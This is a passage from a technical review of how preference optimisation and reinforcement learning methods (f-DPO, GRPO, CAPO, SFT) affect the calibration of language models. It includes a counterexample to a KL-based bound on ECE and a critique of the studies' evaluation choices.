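The theorem is false for ECE as researchers usually define it. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) shows that a tiny change in a model's predictions can change its ECE by almost one half. Suppose a test has two yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. A model that gives both answers 50% on each question has an ECE of zero. Now suppose it gives the correct answer 51% on each question. Every answer with 51% confidence is right and every answer with 49% confidence is wrong, so the ECE is 0.49. The KL between the old and new predictions is only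 0.0002 nats, for which the theorem would allow the ECE to change by at most 0.04.

The error is in the first step of the proof. ECE groups all predictions with the same confidence and compares their average accuracy with that confidence. The proof treats this as equal to comparing the model's probabilities with the true ones separately for each question. The bound does hold for that stricter measure, on which the model with 50% confidence already has a large error.

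### Calibration in f-DPO's experiment

Wang and colleagues also measured ECE while training Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. They ran f-DPO with reverse KL, JSD, forward KL and three α-divergences, each at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. ECE rose during training, but it rose less when β was larger.

This ECE measures how well the model predicts which of two responses a labeller chose. It does not directly measure factual accuracy, so it does not test the effect that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. A model could predict labellers' choices well and still be overconfident about facts, or the reverse.

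The paper describes the model's confidence as normalised exponentials of scores for the two responses, but doesn't specify whether those scores are the implicit rewards or the model's own log-probabilities. Using log-probabilities can give much more extreme confidence values.

The finding about β is plausible because a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to its starting point. Comparing the penalties at equal β has the same problem here as in the diversity results, since a forward KL model might have a lower ECE only because it stopped learning earlier.

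### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Training a model with a program that checks its answers can harm calibration, even though the program never rewards a wrong answer for sounding confident. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained mathematics models with GRPO and measured their confidence by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to its own text. As accuracy rose, AUC fell, so the models' confidence became a worse guide to which of their answers were right.

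They trace the fall to GRPO's advantages, which depend on whether an answer is correct but not on how confident the model was. In a simplified form, GRPO's gradient raises the average gap between correct and wrong answers to the same question, where the gap is the correct answer's average log-probability per token minus the wrong answer's. If two pairs of answers both start with a gap of 0.5 and training changes the gaps to 2 and −0.5, the average rises to 0.75, but the model is now more confident in the wrong answer than the correct one in the second pair.

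Their method, CAPO, replaces the average gap with a logistic loss, which gives most weight to pairs in the wrong order. In this example, with the setting they used for their larger model, the loss would rise from 0.31 to 0.67, so training would discourage the change. CAPO also ignores correct answers to which the reference model gives very low probability, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it gives very high probability, which may contain only a small error.

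On the AIME 2025 math problems, CAPO's AUC was 0.78 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.63 for GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.79 and 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance. CAPO's accuracy was similar or better. Its better ranking also made confidence more useful for choosing among several sampled answers, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 by 5 points over GRPO at both model sizes.

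These results measure how answers are ranked, not ECE. A model that is 99% confident in its right answers and 95% confident in its wrong ones has a perfect AUC but is overconfident. The GRPO and CAPO runs also had no KL penalty, so they do not show whether a penalty would have preserved calibration.

### Comparisons between training methods

Xie and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of methods, though they discuss PPO only in theory. They trained Qwen3-4B with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data, which covered seven tasks and questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. SFT reduced ECE from 16.3% to 3.4% and raised AUC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable.

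SFT had an advantage in this test because its loss directly trained the probabilities that the researchers measured. The starting model had also been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment provides stronger evidence that SFT can repair calibration than it does about how each method affects a well-calibrated model.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar contrast. GRPO models were 3% more accurate than SFT models on average but remained extremely overconfident. SFT brought ECE down to about 7% on a common-sense test and 4% on content moderation. However, only the GRPO models reasoned before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning first disrupts calibration even in base models, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

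None of these studies compares DPO with PPO, or one penalty with another, at matched quality. Such a test would require training copies of one well-calibrated model with each method and penalty at several values of β, then comparing ECE on factual questions among models with equal accuracy and similar win rates.
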